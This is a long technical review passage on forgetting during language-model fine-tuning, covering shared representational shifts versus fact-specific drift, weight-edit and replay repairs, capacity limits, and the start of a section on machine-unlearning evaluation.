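Let s be the distance that the old states have moved together, and σ the length of the individual part of a state, which distinguishes one fact from another. Normalization fixes the total length, so the individual part shrinks as the shift grows. Its share of the length is σ/√(s² + σ²), which is 71% when s equals σ. At the lowest point of the collapse in the simulations, the individual parts had lost about a third of their size.

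Early in fine-tuning, the network is confidently wrong about the new subjects because their individual parts point to wrong answers. A larger shift shrinks those parts, making the network less confident in these answers and reducing the error, so gradient descent enlarges the shift. Once the individual parts point to the right answers, the shift holds down the network's confidence in them, so gradient descent reduces the shift for both the new facts and the old ones.

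Palit and colleagues express this in one equation:

ṡ = α√d · σ(σγ_sh − sγ_ind) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

The shared margin, γ_sh, measures how much the shared direction favours the right answers to the new facts over the network's current predictions. The individual margin, γ_ind, measures the same thing for the individual parts. Everything else in the equation is positive, except s at the very start, so the shift grows when σγ_sh is larger than sγ_ind and shrinks when σγ_sh is smaller.

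At the start s is zero, so only the shared margin determines the direction of the shift. The shared margin soon falls to nearly zero, because the shared direction can move predictions into the right half but can't move them toward a particular answer within it. From then on, the shift grows while the individual margin is negative, because −sγ_ind is positive, and starts to shrink when the individual margin turns positive. In the simulations the shift peaked at that point, whatever the learning rate, the batch size or the number of new facts.

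The recovery is incomplete for several reasons. Both margins fade as the network learns the new facts, so the shift stops shrinking before it is gone. The readout also learns to favour the new answers, and nothing in training reverses that. Freezing the readout raised the recovered accuracy from 56% to 61%. After about 1,000 steps, removing the part of the update that acts on the shared direction raised recall from 55% to 91%. Most of the shortfall at that point therefore came from the remaining shift, and the rest came from drift.

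A fuller version of the equation matched the measured shift to within 1% of its range. The researchers used the margins they measured at each step as inputs, so the match confirms that they have identified the forces on the shift, but the equation doesn't predict how the margins will change.

### What happens without each ingredient

The full path of collapse, recovery and erosion appeared only when the simulation included three ingredients:

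| Ingredient | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|
| Keys with a shared part | The collapse slows until only gradual forgetting remains |
| New answers concentrated in one half | Only gradual forgetting remains |
| Normalization | The old facts collapse and never recover |

When the new answers came from both halves, the old states still moved together nearly as far, but the push towards the half without A's answers was only a tenth as large. How much a shift hides therefore depends on whether the readout responds to movement in that direction.

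Normalization produces the recovery, but the collapse can happen without it. Without normalization, the equation reduces to ṡ = αγ_sh, which has no term that reduces the shift, so the facts of A are just as hidden and stay hidden. A failure of old scores to recover during further training is therefore not evidence that the content is gone.

Palit and colleagues call their minimal model deliberately extreme. They expect recovery through normalization to be weaker on real data, though they think the collapse may be more general.

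### Subtracting the shift in a Transformer

The researchers tested this account in the Transformer, a network they had not designed around it. When recall of A in the attention-only version had fallen to 12%, the network still ranked the right answer first among the answers in A's half for 86% of the facts. Each half contained at least 60 possible answers, so guessing would be right less than 2% of the time. The right answers for A were therefore being outranked by the new answers, and seldom by other answers in A's half.

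For the main test, the researchers measured how much each possible answer's score had changed since fine-tuning began. They averaged these changes over all the facts of A about the same attribute and subtracted the average from each fact's scores. The collapse disappeared, leaving only a slow decline. In the version with the usual feedforward layers, which process each word's representation separately, accuracy at the lowest point of the collapse rose from 53% to 99%. The researchers used the same list of corrections for all 2,000 people, so it can't have supplied anyone's birthplace. This makes the result cleaner evidence of access loss than most retraining tests.

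Keeping only the common part of the changes also produced a collapse and a recovery, but the collapse was shallower than the real one. The shift brought many old answers close to losing, and drift then made them lose. Drift alone caused no collapse in either version. It can therefore take both the shift and drift to make a fact fail, and removing either one may restore the fact.

The researchers also restored one group of weights at a time to find where the network had stored the shift. In the attention-only version, 84% of it was in the weights that determine what content attention passes on, and 11% was in those that determine which words attention draws on. In the version with feedforward layers, the shift was split about evenly between those layers and attention's content weights.

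### Removing one direction from a language model

Palit and colleagues then tested OLMo 2 1B, an open language model that had learned its facts from ordinary text. They tracked 422 facts, such as companies' headquarters and people's citizenship, and the model recalled 87% of them. In separate runs, they fine-tuned it on facts about invented people or about real products whose makers it didn't know. No new answer began with the same token as a tracked old answer.

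Recall of the old facts rose to about 93% before it began to collapse. For each newly correct answer, the model had already ranked that answer above the other possible answers, but below a continuation that wasn't an answer. Training on plain statements of fact evidently made the model more likely to give an answer at all.

The old facts appeared in many different prompts, so there was no single set of states to average. The researchers worked on the weights instead. Subtracting a weight matrix's original values from its current ones gives its update, ΔW. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple parts, each of which responds to one direction in the input and writes one direction in the output:

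ΔW = c₁u₁v₁ᵀ + c₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The sizes c run from largest to smallest, and the first part is called the top singular direction. If the new facts all push the same way, that push should dominate the first part. The researchers therefore removed the first part from each of the model's 112 attention and feedforward matrices, and compared the result with removing a random part of the same size:

| New facts | Step | Old facts, as trained | Old facts, top direction removed | Old facts, random direction removed | New facts, as trained | New facts, top direction removed |
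|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% | 100% | 66% |

The top direction typically accounted for only about 15% of an update's squared size, but removing it at step 80 reversed 83% of the drop in performance on the old facts for invented people and all of the drop for real products. At step 400, removing it reversed 65% of the drop for invented people and 75% for real products.

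The edit also removed much of what the model had just learned, so it might merely rewind the training. For real products at step 400, the edited model recalled 79% of the old facts and 66% of the new ones. When the unedited model first reached 66% on the new facts, it recalled 72% of the old ones. The edit therefore beats stopping early by 7 points, rather than the 24 that the table suggests.

The random control is also weaker than it looks. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) point out that a network may hardly respond to a random direction, so changing that direction shows little. They used differences between real internal states as their control instead. A comparable control here would remove the second or third part of each update, rescaled to the size of the first.

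The edit is also hard to interpret because it uses the original weights, which contain the old answers. Subtracting the whole update would restore every old fact, so it would not show what had survived. Removing one direction per matrix restores far less of the original weights, but across 112 matrices it could still restore some information about particular facts. The subtraction test in the small Transformer and the recovery during training both avoid this problem.

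### Why recovery depended on the new facts

With invented people, recall of the old facts collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then gradually declined. With real products, recall kept falling even after the model had learned every new fact.

Palit and colleagues explain the difference by what a subject reveals about its answer. The researchers assigned employers and cities to the invented people at random, so once the shared direction had moved predictions to the right group of answers, it had nothing more to offer. A product does give a hint, since a car is likely to come from a carmaker. The shared direction therefore went on helping the model choose among the new answers. In terms of the equation, γ_sh stayed positive. The shift then settles where the two forces balance, at

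s* = σγ_sh / γ_ind

If the shared margin is close to zero, so is s*, and the shift mostly disappears. The shift remains, and the old facts stay hidden, if the margin stays substantial. The regularities that help a model learn new facts quickly may therefore stop it from recovering the old ones.

The edit supports part of this explanation. Removing the top direction brought recall to 79%, higher than the 70% for invented people, so most of the missing facts were still accessible. The edit should have helped less if recall of the old facts had kept falling because real products did more lasting damage.

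But as Palit and colleagues acknowledge, the two sets of new facts differed in other ways. One set was about people, with answers drawn from 66 names, and the other was about products, with answers drawn from 407 manufacturers. The model also learned the product facts much sooner. They tested only one pretrained model. A more convincing test would use the same invented names and answers in both runs and change only whether some feature of the name predicts the type of answer.

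### Learning rate and the depth of the collapse

If the shift goes away when the network learns the individual facts, the timing of the low point should depend on that learning, not on the number of steps. Palit and colleagues varied the learning rate and batch size of the attention-only Transformer, which moved the low point from step 34 to step 100. But each time, the network had learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts by then. With 125 new people instead of 500, the low point came when the network had learned 89% of the new facts, and the collapse was shallower. This fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that tasks with only 20 or 200 new people caused little forgetting.

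A higher learning rate made the collapse deeper. The theory doesn't explain this, because it treats training as a continuous motion in which the learning rate changes only the speed. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, suggest a reason. They fine-tuned four models of about a billion weights and found that, at the same error on the new data, higher rates had changed the internal representations more and damaged general abilities more. In a single step, the representations changed roughly in proportion to the step's size, but the reduction in error grew more slowly. Reaching the same error in large steps therefore changes the representations more.

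*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (Prashant, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) derives a related limit. For a small learning rate η and a current training error L, one step can increase the old error by at most an amount roughly proportional to η√L. This limit is highest early in fine-tuning, which is when the collapse occurs. The paper therefore makes the learning rate proportional to 1/√L, so that it starts low and rises as the error falls. On a set of invented author profiles, Qwen3-4B reached 83.3% accuracy this way, against 83.5% with standard training. Its average score on four general benchmarks rose by 0.1 points, whereas with standard training it fell by 9.6. A constant low rate also reduced the damage, but the model learned much less. The experiments measured only scores, so we can't tell how much of the avoided loss would have been loss of access.

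In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, a lower learning rate only delayed the collapse, perhaps because training on facts about 20,000 new people sustained the shared shift long enough to hide the old facts at every rate they tried.

### What fact-specific drift destroys

The rest of an old state's movement, beyond the common shift, comes from chance overlaps between the specific parts of its key and those of the new keys. These overlaps differ for every old fact, so they change the distances between old states. The equation for this movement has no term that depends on how far a state has already drifted, so nothing pulls the state back. The drift continues as long as the network makes errors on the new facts.

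Its typical size in the minimal model is

ε ≈ √((1 − α)/d) ‖ΔW⊥‖

where ΔW⊥ is the part of the update to W₁ that doesn't act on the shared direction. With α at 0.5 and d at 128, each old state drifts by about a sixteenth of the size of that part. For an update of a given size, a network with more hidden numbers therefore exposes each old fact to less drift.

Drift damages the link between a particular subject and its answer. When the minimal model got a fact from A wrong, it gave the answer to the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as the answer to a randomly chosen new fact. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports a matching pattern in language models, which forgot more when the keys of new and stored facts overlapped more. When the new subjects were arbitrary identifiers, forgetting was at most 4 percentage points, even after models learned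 a million new facts, but it was much greater when the subjects had meaningful names.

B shows that drift can erode facts without a collapse. The common shift raised all the answers in B's half by about the same amount, so it hid few of B's facts. But drift and changes to the readout steadily eroded those facts, and subtracting the shift hardly helped. Partway through training, A and B could have the same score, even though subtracting the shift would recover most of A's missing answers and only a minority of B's.

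Preventing the collapse doesn't prevent this erosion. In the minimal model, the researchers blocked changes along the shared direction throughout fine-tuning. The network still learned the new facts, and recall of the old ones never collapsed. But after 5,000 steps it recalled only 45% of the old facts, compared with 51% without the block. Replaying 16 of the 128 old facts raised the lowest point in recall of the others from 17% to 50%, but raised their final recall only from 54% to 62%. Replay counteracts the shift that all the old facts share, but it can do little about drift specific to each fact that isn't replayed.

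### Independent evidence for two speeds

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, found a similar separation without teaching any new facts. They trained Transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar, then continued on sequences that used only some of its rules. The models soon almost stopped using the deleted rules when generating sequences. But when given a sequence that used those rules, they could still interpret them and predict what came next. They lost that ability only after orders of magnitude more training. A similar pattern appeared in a model that had learned two languages and was then trained on only one.

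The two changes also responded differently to the learning rate η. The time it took to suppress the old behaviour was proportional to 1/η, and the time it took to lose the representations was proportional to 1/η², so halving the rate doubles the first time and quadruples the second. Random steps produce the 1/η² pattern because, after t steps of size η in random directions, the typical distance from the starting point is η√t. Reaching a fixed distance therefore takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η².

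The two studies give slightly different causes for the drift. In the minimal model of Palit and colleagues, drift comes from errors on the new facts and slows as those errors vanish. Luo and colleagues attribute it to noise in the updates, which continues long after the behaviour has settled. If both causes operate in large models, a long fine-tuning run could keep eroding old content even when the model has little left to learn.

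### How general the one-direction repair is

Other studies have found that fine-tuning adds something close to a constant to a model's internal states. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found this in many cases of training with LoRA, a common type of adapter. Minder and colleagues found such a constant even when their narrowly fine-tuned models read unrelated text. Undoing the change along the constant's direction made three models worse at predicting the fine-tuning data and two of them better at predicting ordinary text. Mixing unrelated text into the training data shrank the constant, and broad training for chat left little or no trace of one. A shared shift may therefore come mainly from narrow training data.

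Editing the update has worked in other settings too. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, traced forgetting in LoRA models to a few new, large singular directions in the weights. Scaling these down made the models significantly better at predicting their original training data, with little loss on the new task. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) deals with a related fault, in which a model applies a newly learned fact in unrelated contexts. Pruning part of each update was one of two methods that reduced this by 50% to 95% while the model still learned the fact.

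However, the top direction is not always the harmful one. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) kept the largest singular directions of each update and removed the many small ones as noise. Across 14 fine-tuned models, this reversed about 81% of the damage to other abilities and kept about 97% of the performance on the new task. The stage of training may explain part of the conflict. At the bottom of the collapse in the small Transformer with feedforward layers, the effect of removing the top direction had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the common shift. After 1,200 steps, the similarity had fallen to 0.49. In a finished model, the top direction may mostly contain the new skill. Abro and Tahir also measured broad abilities such as mathematical reasoning, which may fail for different reasons than recall of single facts does.

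Some damage may also be in weights that the edit doesn't touch. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, trained several models, including OLMo 2 1B, on Korean text and measured how much worse they became at predicting English and code. Much of the loss came from the output embeddings, the weights used to score each possible next token, for tokens that were rare in the Korean text. Training lowers the scores of absent tokens slightly but persistently, and the Adam optimizer, which rescales each weight's updates, turns these small pushes into full-sized steps. Slowing those updates during training prevented 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven of eight settings, but editing the altered embeddings afterwards recovered less than 5%. Palit and colleagues left OLMo 2 1B's output embeddings as training had changed them, so their repair could not have reversed this kind of damage.

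## Limited capacity, overwriting and the choice of repair

Drift can erode old facts even in a network with plenty of room for new ones. In a full network, learning something new must displace something old, however carefully developers train it. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Forgetting in Language Models*, using language models small enough to fill up.

### How much a small model can hold

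A model's capacity is the largest amount of information about its training data that its weights can store. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) puts it at about 2 bits per weight, based on invented facts that were each repeated 1,000 times in training. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) used random token sequences instead. No general rule can predict a random token, so a model can beat chance only by memorizing. As the researchers added data, the amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

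Marek and colleagues take 2 to 4 bits per weight as the typical capacity. Many of their experiments use a model with 6 million weights, which could hold 12 to 24 million bits, or at most 3 megabytes. A birthday chosen at random from 67,200 dates, as in the invented biographies of Zheng and colleagues, takes about 16 bits to store. The model could hold about 750,000 to 1.5 million such birthdays if it stored nothing else.

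Let C be the capacity. If the new information can't be inferred from the old, then

I_old ≤ C − I_new

where I_old and I_new are the amounts of each that the weights hold after the new training. A full model that learns 100,000 more birthdays needs 1.6 million bits for them, so it has to lose between 7% and 13% of what it had stored. No prompt or reminder could bring that part back, because the weights no longer have room for it.

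The estimate of 2 to 4 bits per weight may be too high for some models. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only about 0.8 in another family of Transformers. At that rate, the 6-million-weight model would store about 5 million bits. The argument holds for any finite limit, but a model with a lower limit would reach it sooner.

### English and Spanish in six million weights

Marek and colleagues first trained a small model on various mixtures of English and Spanish web text until it stopped improving. No mixture gave a low error on both languages. This is a useful control because the model was trained on both languages from the start, so training order can't explain the conflict.

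They then fine-tuned two models on Spanish, with a penalty for changing their earlier predictions. One was the 6-million-weight model, which they had trained on 100 billion tokens, or about 17,000 per weight. The other had been trained on only 20 tokens per weight, close to the amount that makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation. If a model can store 2 to 4 bits per weight, the first could store one bit for every 4,250 to 8,500 training tokens, and the second one for every 5 to 10.

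The lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. In the heavily trained model, every improvement in Spanish came with some loss of English, and changing the strength of the penalty only shifted the balance between the two languages.

Further runs varied the length of training and the size of the model separately. With a weak penalty, every model reached the target error in Spanish but became much worse at English. With a strong penalty, the small or heavily trained models still hadn't reached the target after 100 passes through the Spanish text. Among models that began with the same error on the original text, the larger ones forgot less.

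Marek and colleagues inferred how full the models were from size, training length and error, without measuring how many bits the models had stored. Long training may also make a model harder to fine-tune for other reasons. But the failure of mixed training and the advantage of larger models both support the capacity explanation. Limited capacity sets a minimum for content loss. The researchers ran no recovery test, so the damage under a weak penalty may also have included access loss.

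### Overwriting with room to spare

A model can also lose old facts long before it is full. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a Transformer with 44 million non-embedding weights on biographies of 64,000 invented people and then on new people. At 2 bits per weight, that is nearly 1,400 bits for each of the original people, far more than a name and six attributes need. But performance on the original people collapsed within about a hundred updates, before the model had learned much about the new ones.

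The researchers attribute the problem partly to overconfidence. The model had begun to give confident wrong answers about people it had never seen, so fine-tuning started with large errors to correct. Adding more new people made the collapse worse. Mixing in old biographies reduced the final loss but didn't prevent the initial collapse.

The researchers conclude that new facts corrupt the associations stored in the feedforward layers. The model's attention patterns hardly changed, which suggests that the collapse didn't happen because the model stopped attending to the person's name, a failure that would have left the stored facts intact. The researchers also reproduced the collapse in a tiny network without attention, which had learned to match 8,192 random keys to 30 possible values. Further training on people the model already knew caused no such collapse. In one run, accuracy on people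 who had appeared only rarely rose from about 50% to nearly 70%.

These experiments are better evidence of where the damage occurs than of whether it is permanent. The minimal memory that Palit and colleagues built has no attention either, and much of its early collapse was reversible. Zucchet and colleagues describe much of the old knowledge as erased, but they didn't retrain the model on some of the people it had learned about earlier and test it on the others. The sudden drop may have been mostly a shift shared across the old knowledge, with slower corruption happening at the same time.

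*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* reports a million-fact experiment in which realistic names for invented places lowered accuracy on old facts by 39 percentage points, while arbitrary identifiers caused little forgetting. A shortage of capacity should have caused similar forgetting in both cases.

In a smaller test with 10,000 new facts, the researchers replaced parts of the realistic names with random characters. The drop shrank from 10.3 points with no replacement to 7.2 and then 3.8 as they replaced more of each name, and to 2.1 with entirely random identifiers. So when a model of ordinary size learns a modest number of facts, overlap with stored facts is more likely to cause forgetting than a lack of capacity. The researchers also acknowledge that this interference may damage recall without erasing the facts.

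### Penalizing changed predictions

Marek and colleagues define forgetting as a change in the model's predictions on old text, so their remedy is to penalize that change:

L_total = L_new + λ L_replay

L_new is the error on the new data, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. L_replay measures how far the predictions on old text have moved from those of a frozen copy of the original model. Their preferred measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

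L_replay = E[log p_frozen(x) − log p_current(x)]

where the average is over texts x drawn from the frozen copy. It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities.

Developers often no longer have the old text, or never had it. But a language model learns to imitate the distribution of its training text, so text it generates can stand in for the original. The researchers sample this text from the frozen copy and store no old examples. The new training doesn't change p_frozen, so reducing the divergence is on average the same as ordinary next-token training on the samples. Ordinary training is noisier because it treats each sampled token as the only right one, whereas the divergence can use the frozen copy's probabilities for every possible token.

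A model with 2 million weights learned addition, digit reversal, sorting and modular addition in turn. Without replay, each new task wiped out its performance on the earlier ones, and with self-generated replay it forgot nothing. When a model with 205 million weights trained on mathematical text, forgetting was lowest with the KL penalty, whether the replayed text was real or self-generated. LoRA adapters learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more.

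In *Capacity-Gated Forgetting in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, Narula, Sharma and colleagues report a similar benefit in a larger model. They adapted a 9-billion-weight Qwen model to medical exam questions and measured forgetting across 57 other subjects. Their forgetting score was 0.352 without replay, 0.142 with replay of 100 real examples and 0.070 with replay of 100 self-generated ones. The medical score was about 78% in all three cases.

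Penalizing changes in a model's predictions can help even without old text. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* applies this penalty on the new training examples, comparing predictions with those of a copy of the model that has learned only the question format. This cut the drop on old facts from about 15 points to 2, while the model learned nearly as many new facts. Penalizing changes to the weights didn't work nearly as well, because it resists all weight changes, including those needed to learn, whereas a penalty on predictions resists only changes that affect the output.

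Replay has also failed in some settings, such as the full model, where it could not make room. Zheng and colleagues found that replaying questions the model had generated itself protected far fewer old answers than replaying stored questions. The experiments differ in many ways, but coverage may explain part of the conflict. A modest sample of a model's own text will contain plenty of ordinary grammar and common knowledge, but it may never mention a particular person's birthday. Marek and colleagues mostly measured average error on text, which could stay low while many rare facts disappeared. The evidence for self-generated replay is strong for broad abilities and mixed for individual facts.

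### Learning rates and an instruction-tuned model

Marek and colleagues trained 6-million-weight models to the same error on English, then fine-tuned them to the same error on Spanish. The models forgot less when the original training used a high learning rate and the fine-tuning used a low one. The high original rate may help by leaving the model in a flatter region, where small changes to the weights affect the error less.

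Lowering the fine-tuning rate had diminishing returns, and at low rates, halving it doubled the number of updates needed with no further benefit. With replay, the models could train at a high rate, and so finish much sooner, without most of the forgetting that a high rate otherwise causes.

These models had only been trained to continue text. Instruction tuning trains a model to respond in conversation, which makes it harder to get a fair sample of its original training text. When the researchers gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that opens a text, it produced passages typical of that earlier training, including the title of a clinical trial, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code.

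They then trained it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and measured forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. Standard fine-tuning lowered those scores. The KL penalty almost eliminated the drop, whether it was applied to the model's own text or to text from the training data of another model, OLMo 3. Ordinary next-token training on the OLMo text caused more forgetting than no replay, possibly because the model was then learning a second unfamiliar kind of text. Developers who use another model's training data for replay should therefore penalize changes in their model's predictions on that data instead of training the model to reproduce it.

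This is the only test in the study with a model of a billion weights or more, and most of the others used models of at most 46 million. Nearly all the experiments added just one new task, so they don't establish how well the method works over a long series of updates.

### The stability gap

Replay can preserve final accuracy on old tasks and still let it drop sharply during training. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, tested image classifiers after every update, whereas most earlier studies tested them only at the end of each task. Accuracy on old tasks fell sharply whenever a new task began, then partly recovered, a pattern they named the stability gap.

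In a sequence of 20 tasks with replay, average accuracy at the end was 32.9%. But each earlier task's lowest accuracy after the model had learned it averaged only 0.5%. Testing every 1,000 updates would have put that figure at 3.6%, because it would have missed the lowest points. The gap between lowest and final accuracy also appeared with methods that penalize changes to weights or outputs.

The form of the penalty may be one reason. While the model still matches its frozen copy, L_replay is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is zero. The first update therefore depends only on the new data, and the penalty takes effect only after the model's predictions have changed. More old data doesn't solve this, since *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) found the gap even when the model retrained on all the old data.

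The gap can appear even when the new data are of the same kind as the old. *Chunking* (2023) found it when a model received a single dataset in successive portions, though De Lange and colleagues found that it grew as tasks became less alike. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reduced the gap by making the switch between tasks gradual. Researchers have also seen the gap when language models continue their original training on new text, but *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey, describes it as still poorly explained in theory.

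Some of the rebound during replay may be relearning, because the old data include the answers. That makes it weaker evidence of access loss than the recovery Palit and colleagues saw without replay.

The time of the test can also change the diagnosis. Suppose a model that originally scored 90% goes through a collapse, a rebound and then slow erosion. At three points, its developers retrain a copy on some of the old facts and test the others. For simplicity, assume that a never-trained reference would gain nothing:

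| Time of test | Score before retraining | Score on held-out facts after retraining | Share of the drop that was access loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the collapse | 10% | 85% | 94% |
| After the rebound | 70% | 80% | 50% |
| End of a long run | 55% | 60% | 14% |

The share of missing facts that a short reminder can restore falls partly because the rebound has already reversed much of the access loss, and partly because erosion has added content loss. Developers who tested only when performance was lowest would expect a short reminder to fix almost everything, but by the end of the run most of the missing facts would need teaching again. They should test the version of the model they intend to repair.

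### Detecting spurious forgetting during training

*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* proposes a monitor that makes this diagnosis automatically. Every 100 updates, it computes an alignment score A, which measures how closely the output matches the right answer. It also computes a reversibility score R from A, the similarity of the internal states to their earlier values, and the size of the gradient. With ΔP as the drop in performance, the two feed into a third score:

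S = 0.4(1 − A) + 0.4R + 0.2ΔP

The monitor classifies forgetting as spurious when S and R both exceed 0.6 and A is below 0.7. It would then retrain only the output layer, using 50 to 100 old examples. If it classified the loss as real, it would use replay. According to the paper, the monitor identified the type of forgetting correctly in 86.2% to 90.6% of cases when tested on Qwen models with up to 32 billion weights.

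The main weakness is in the labels. The experiment produced "spurious" cases by freezing the bottom 30% of the layers during training, and "true" cases by training for ten passes with very little old data. The monitor may have learned to tell these two procedures apart, which is much easier than telling whether a fact is still stored. The "spurious" cases did recover faster, in about 9 to 13 seconds compared with 115 to 168 for the "true" cases, but retraining on the lost items can't show whether the answers were still stored or newly taught.

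Some of the paper's numbers also conflict. It reports a false positive rate of 3.2% and a false negative rate of 4.1%. With two categories, those rates imply an accuracy of about 96%, well above the reported range. In its example of a detected case, A is 0.48 and accuracy has fallen to 68.3%. Even if the similarity and gradient terms were both 1, S would be at most about 0.59, below the threshold.

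Similarity of internal states is a doubtful signal, because Davari and colleagues found that a network's activations could change greatly and remain almost as useful for the old task. An early warning during training would be valuable, but researchers need to test this one against held-out recovery on facts whose history they control.

### Competence, default behaviour and protocol compliance

A fall in a benchmark score may also reflect a change in how the model tends to answer. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's abilities into competence, default behaviour and protocol compliance. Competence is what it can do with a good prompt, such as solving a mathematics problem. Default behaviour includes how long its answers are and which requests it refuses. Protocol compliance covers following instructions, keeping to a format and using tools correctly.

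In one study, researchers fine-tuned seven models with 4 to 80 billion weights on legal and medical data, and compared each with its original version on 52 measures. An 80-billion-weight Qwen model trained on legal data improved by 0.4% on a standard knowledge test but lost 16.4% on a measure of performance across languages. After instruction fine-tuning, Gemma models became 54.9% less likely to attempt tasks with missing details. The knowledge test alone would not have shown either of these changes.

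Some losses shrank when the researchers then trained the models on pairs of better and worse answers. In Llama models, the loss in instruction following fell from 13.5% to 1.7%. This suggests that the ability had survived, but the models could also have relearned much of it from the 126,000 examples in the preference data. The study had no comparison model that had never been trained on the ability, which would have helped distinguish these explanations.

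CapTrack is well supported as a description of what changes, but it doesn't diagnose the cause. It covers three model families and two subject areas, and the results that depended on AI judges varied by only about 1.1 percentage points between judges. Competence is supposed to mean performance under ideal prompting, but the tests use particular prompts, so a loss of access can look like a loss of competence. Saka's model, for example, lost many of its mathematics points because it left out the marker that the grader required. CapTrack's division is most useful for deciding what to check first. If protocol compliance has fallen, developers should rule out formatting failures before concluding that knowledge is missing.

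### Matching the repair to the loss

Repair restores something a model can no longer do, whereas prevention has to begin before the loss. Freezing layers and using varied examples are forms of prevention, and replay is mainly one too. If replay starts after a model has lost a fact, it needs the old data or a saved copy of the earlier model, because text the model now generates is unlikely to contain that fact. Adding capacity doesn't restore anything, but it makes room to teach the missing material without displacing something else.

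In the table, sibling items are other old items of the same kind as the missing ones:

| Measure | Purpose | Cost | Evidence | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed prompt | Repairs access loss | Very low, since the weights stay the same | Strong in particular cases, including a 48-point gap between two formats | The block doesn't depend on the wording |
| Short retraining on sibling items | Repairs access loss | Some old items and a training run | Strong for invented facts, with accuracy rising from 11% to 96% on held-out questions | Each fact has eroded separately |
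| Refitted output layer | Repairs access loss at the output | Labelled old examples, ideally many | Good for image classifiers, weak for language models | The internal features have decayed |
| Removal of a shared update | Repairs access loss from a common shift | The original weights and some of the new learning | One small Transformer and one pretrained language model | The main direction of change also holds the new skill |
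| Reteaching | Repairs content loss | The right answer to every missing item, and training on each | Certain to work for items the model can still learn | The answers are unavailable, or teaching them damages other facts |
| Replay | Prevents both losses | Old or self-generated text and extra computation | Strong for broad abilities, mixed for individual facts | The model is full, or the replayed text misses the facts at risk |
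| More capacity | Prevents forced overwriting | A larger model, which costs more to train and run | Good in small models, little direct evidence in large ones | The cause is overlap or a common shift |

Developers can usually try the repairs in order of effort, starting with the one that takes the least. Changing the prompt comes first, because it can't do any further damage. Retraining on sibling items comes next and is best done on a copy of the model. It also provides an estimate of how much of the drop is due to access loss. Reteaching comes last and needs to cover only what the other repairs haven't recovered.

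The two hypothetical models that recovered to 84% and 33% on held-out facts show how much the diagnosis matters when choosing a repair. Each originally recalled 900 of every 1,000 facts and fell to 300. A short retraining on sibling items raised the first to 840 and the second to 330, leaving about 60 facts per 1,000 to reteach in the first model and 570 in the second.

If each fact takes 24 varied texts, as in the experiment by O'Neill and colleagues, the first model needs 1,440 texts per 1,000 facts and the second needs 13,680. Without the short retraining, the developers would have had to reteach 600 facts to each model, using 14,400 texts per model. The short retraining saves 90% of that work on the first model but only 5% on the second. Even on the second model it wastes little effort, because many of the facts it covers needed reteaching anyway.

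A larger model would be a poor remedy for either of them. If the 570 missing facts were birthdays, they would take up about 9,100 bits, less than 0.1% of what even the 6-million-weight model can hold. More capacity makes sense when a model can't learn the new material under a strong replay penalty and a model of the same size also fails to learn both old and new data when trained on them together.

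## Unlearning experiments: equal outputs, unequal recovery

Quick recovery on held-out facts is welcome in continual learning, because it means a little retraining can repair the model, but in unlearning it means the knowledge wasn't removed. Developers who remove knowledge from a model want content loss, because anyone who obtains the weights can reverse a loss of access.

The forget set might contain private records, copyrighted text or knowledge that could help somebody build a weapon. The retain set represents everything the model should keep. The ideal result is the model that training from scratch without the forget set would have produced. *Position* (2026), a paper on how loosely researchers use the term "machine unlearning", reserves it for methods that aim at that model and uses "suppression" for methods that only make certain outputs less likely. Retraining a large model for every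 request would cost too much, so developers alter the existing one and hope that the result comes close to the ideal.

### What the common methods change

Gradient difference runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set, which raises the error there, and forwards on the retain set. It minimizes

L = −L_forget + L_retain

Entropy maximization keeps the retain term but trains the model to give every possible next token the same probability when it reads forget-set text. Representation misdirection, or RMU, pushes the activations for forget-set text in certain layers towards a random direction, while keeping those for retain-set text near their original values.

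A model can meet any of these goals without losing anything from its weights. Some of the resulting outputs don't resemble those of a model that never learned the material. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, applied the three methods to a small model trained on English and Korean. Guessing evenly among the roughly 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary would give an error of about 12.5 nats per token. Entropy maximization raised the Korean error from 3.5 to 12.4, whereas gradient difference raised it to 35.1. A model that had never learned Korean would be unlikely to do so much worse than an even guess.

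### Retraining on some facts and testing the others

Deeb and Roger applied held-out recovery to unlearning in a test that later studies have reused. They made a model unlearn a list of independent facts and split the list at random into T, for retraining, and V, for testing.

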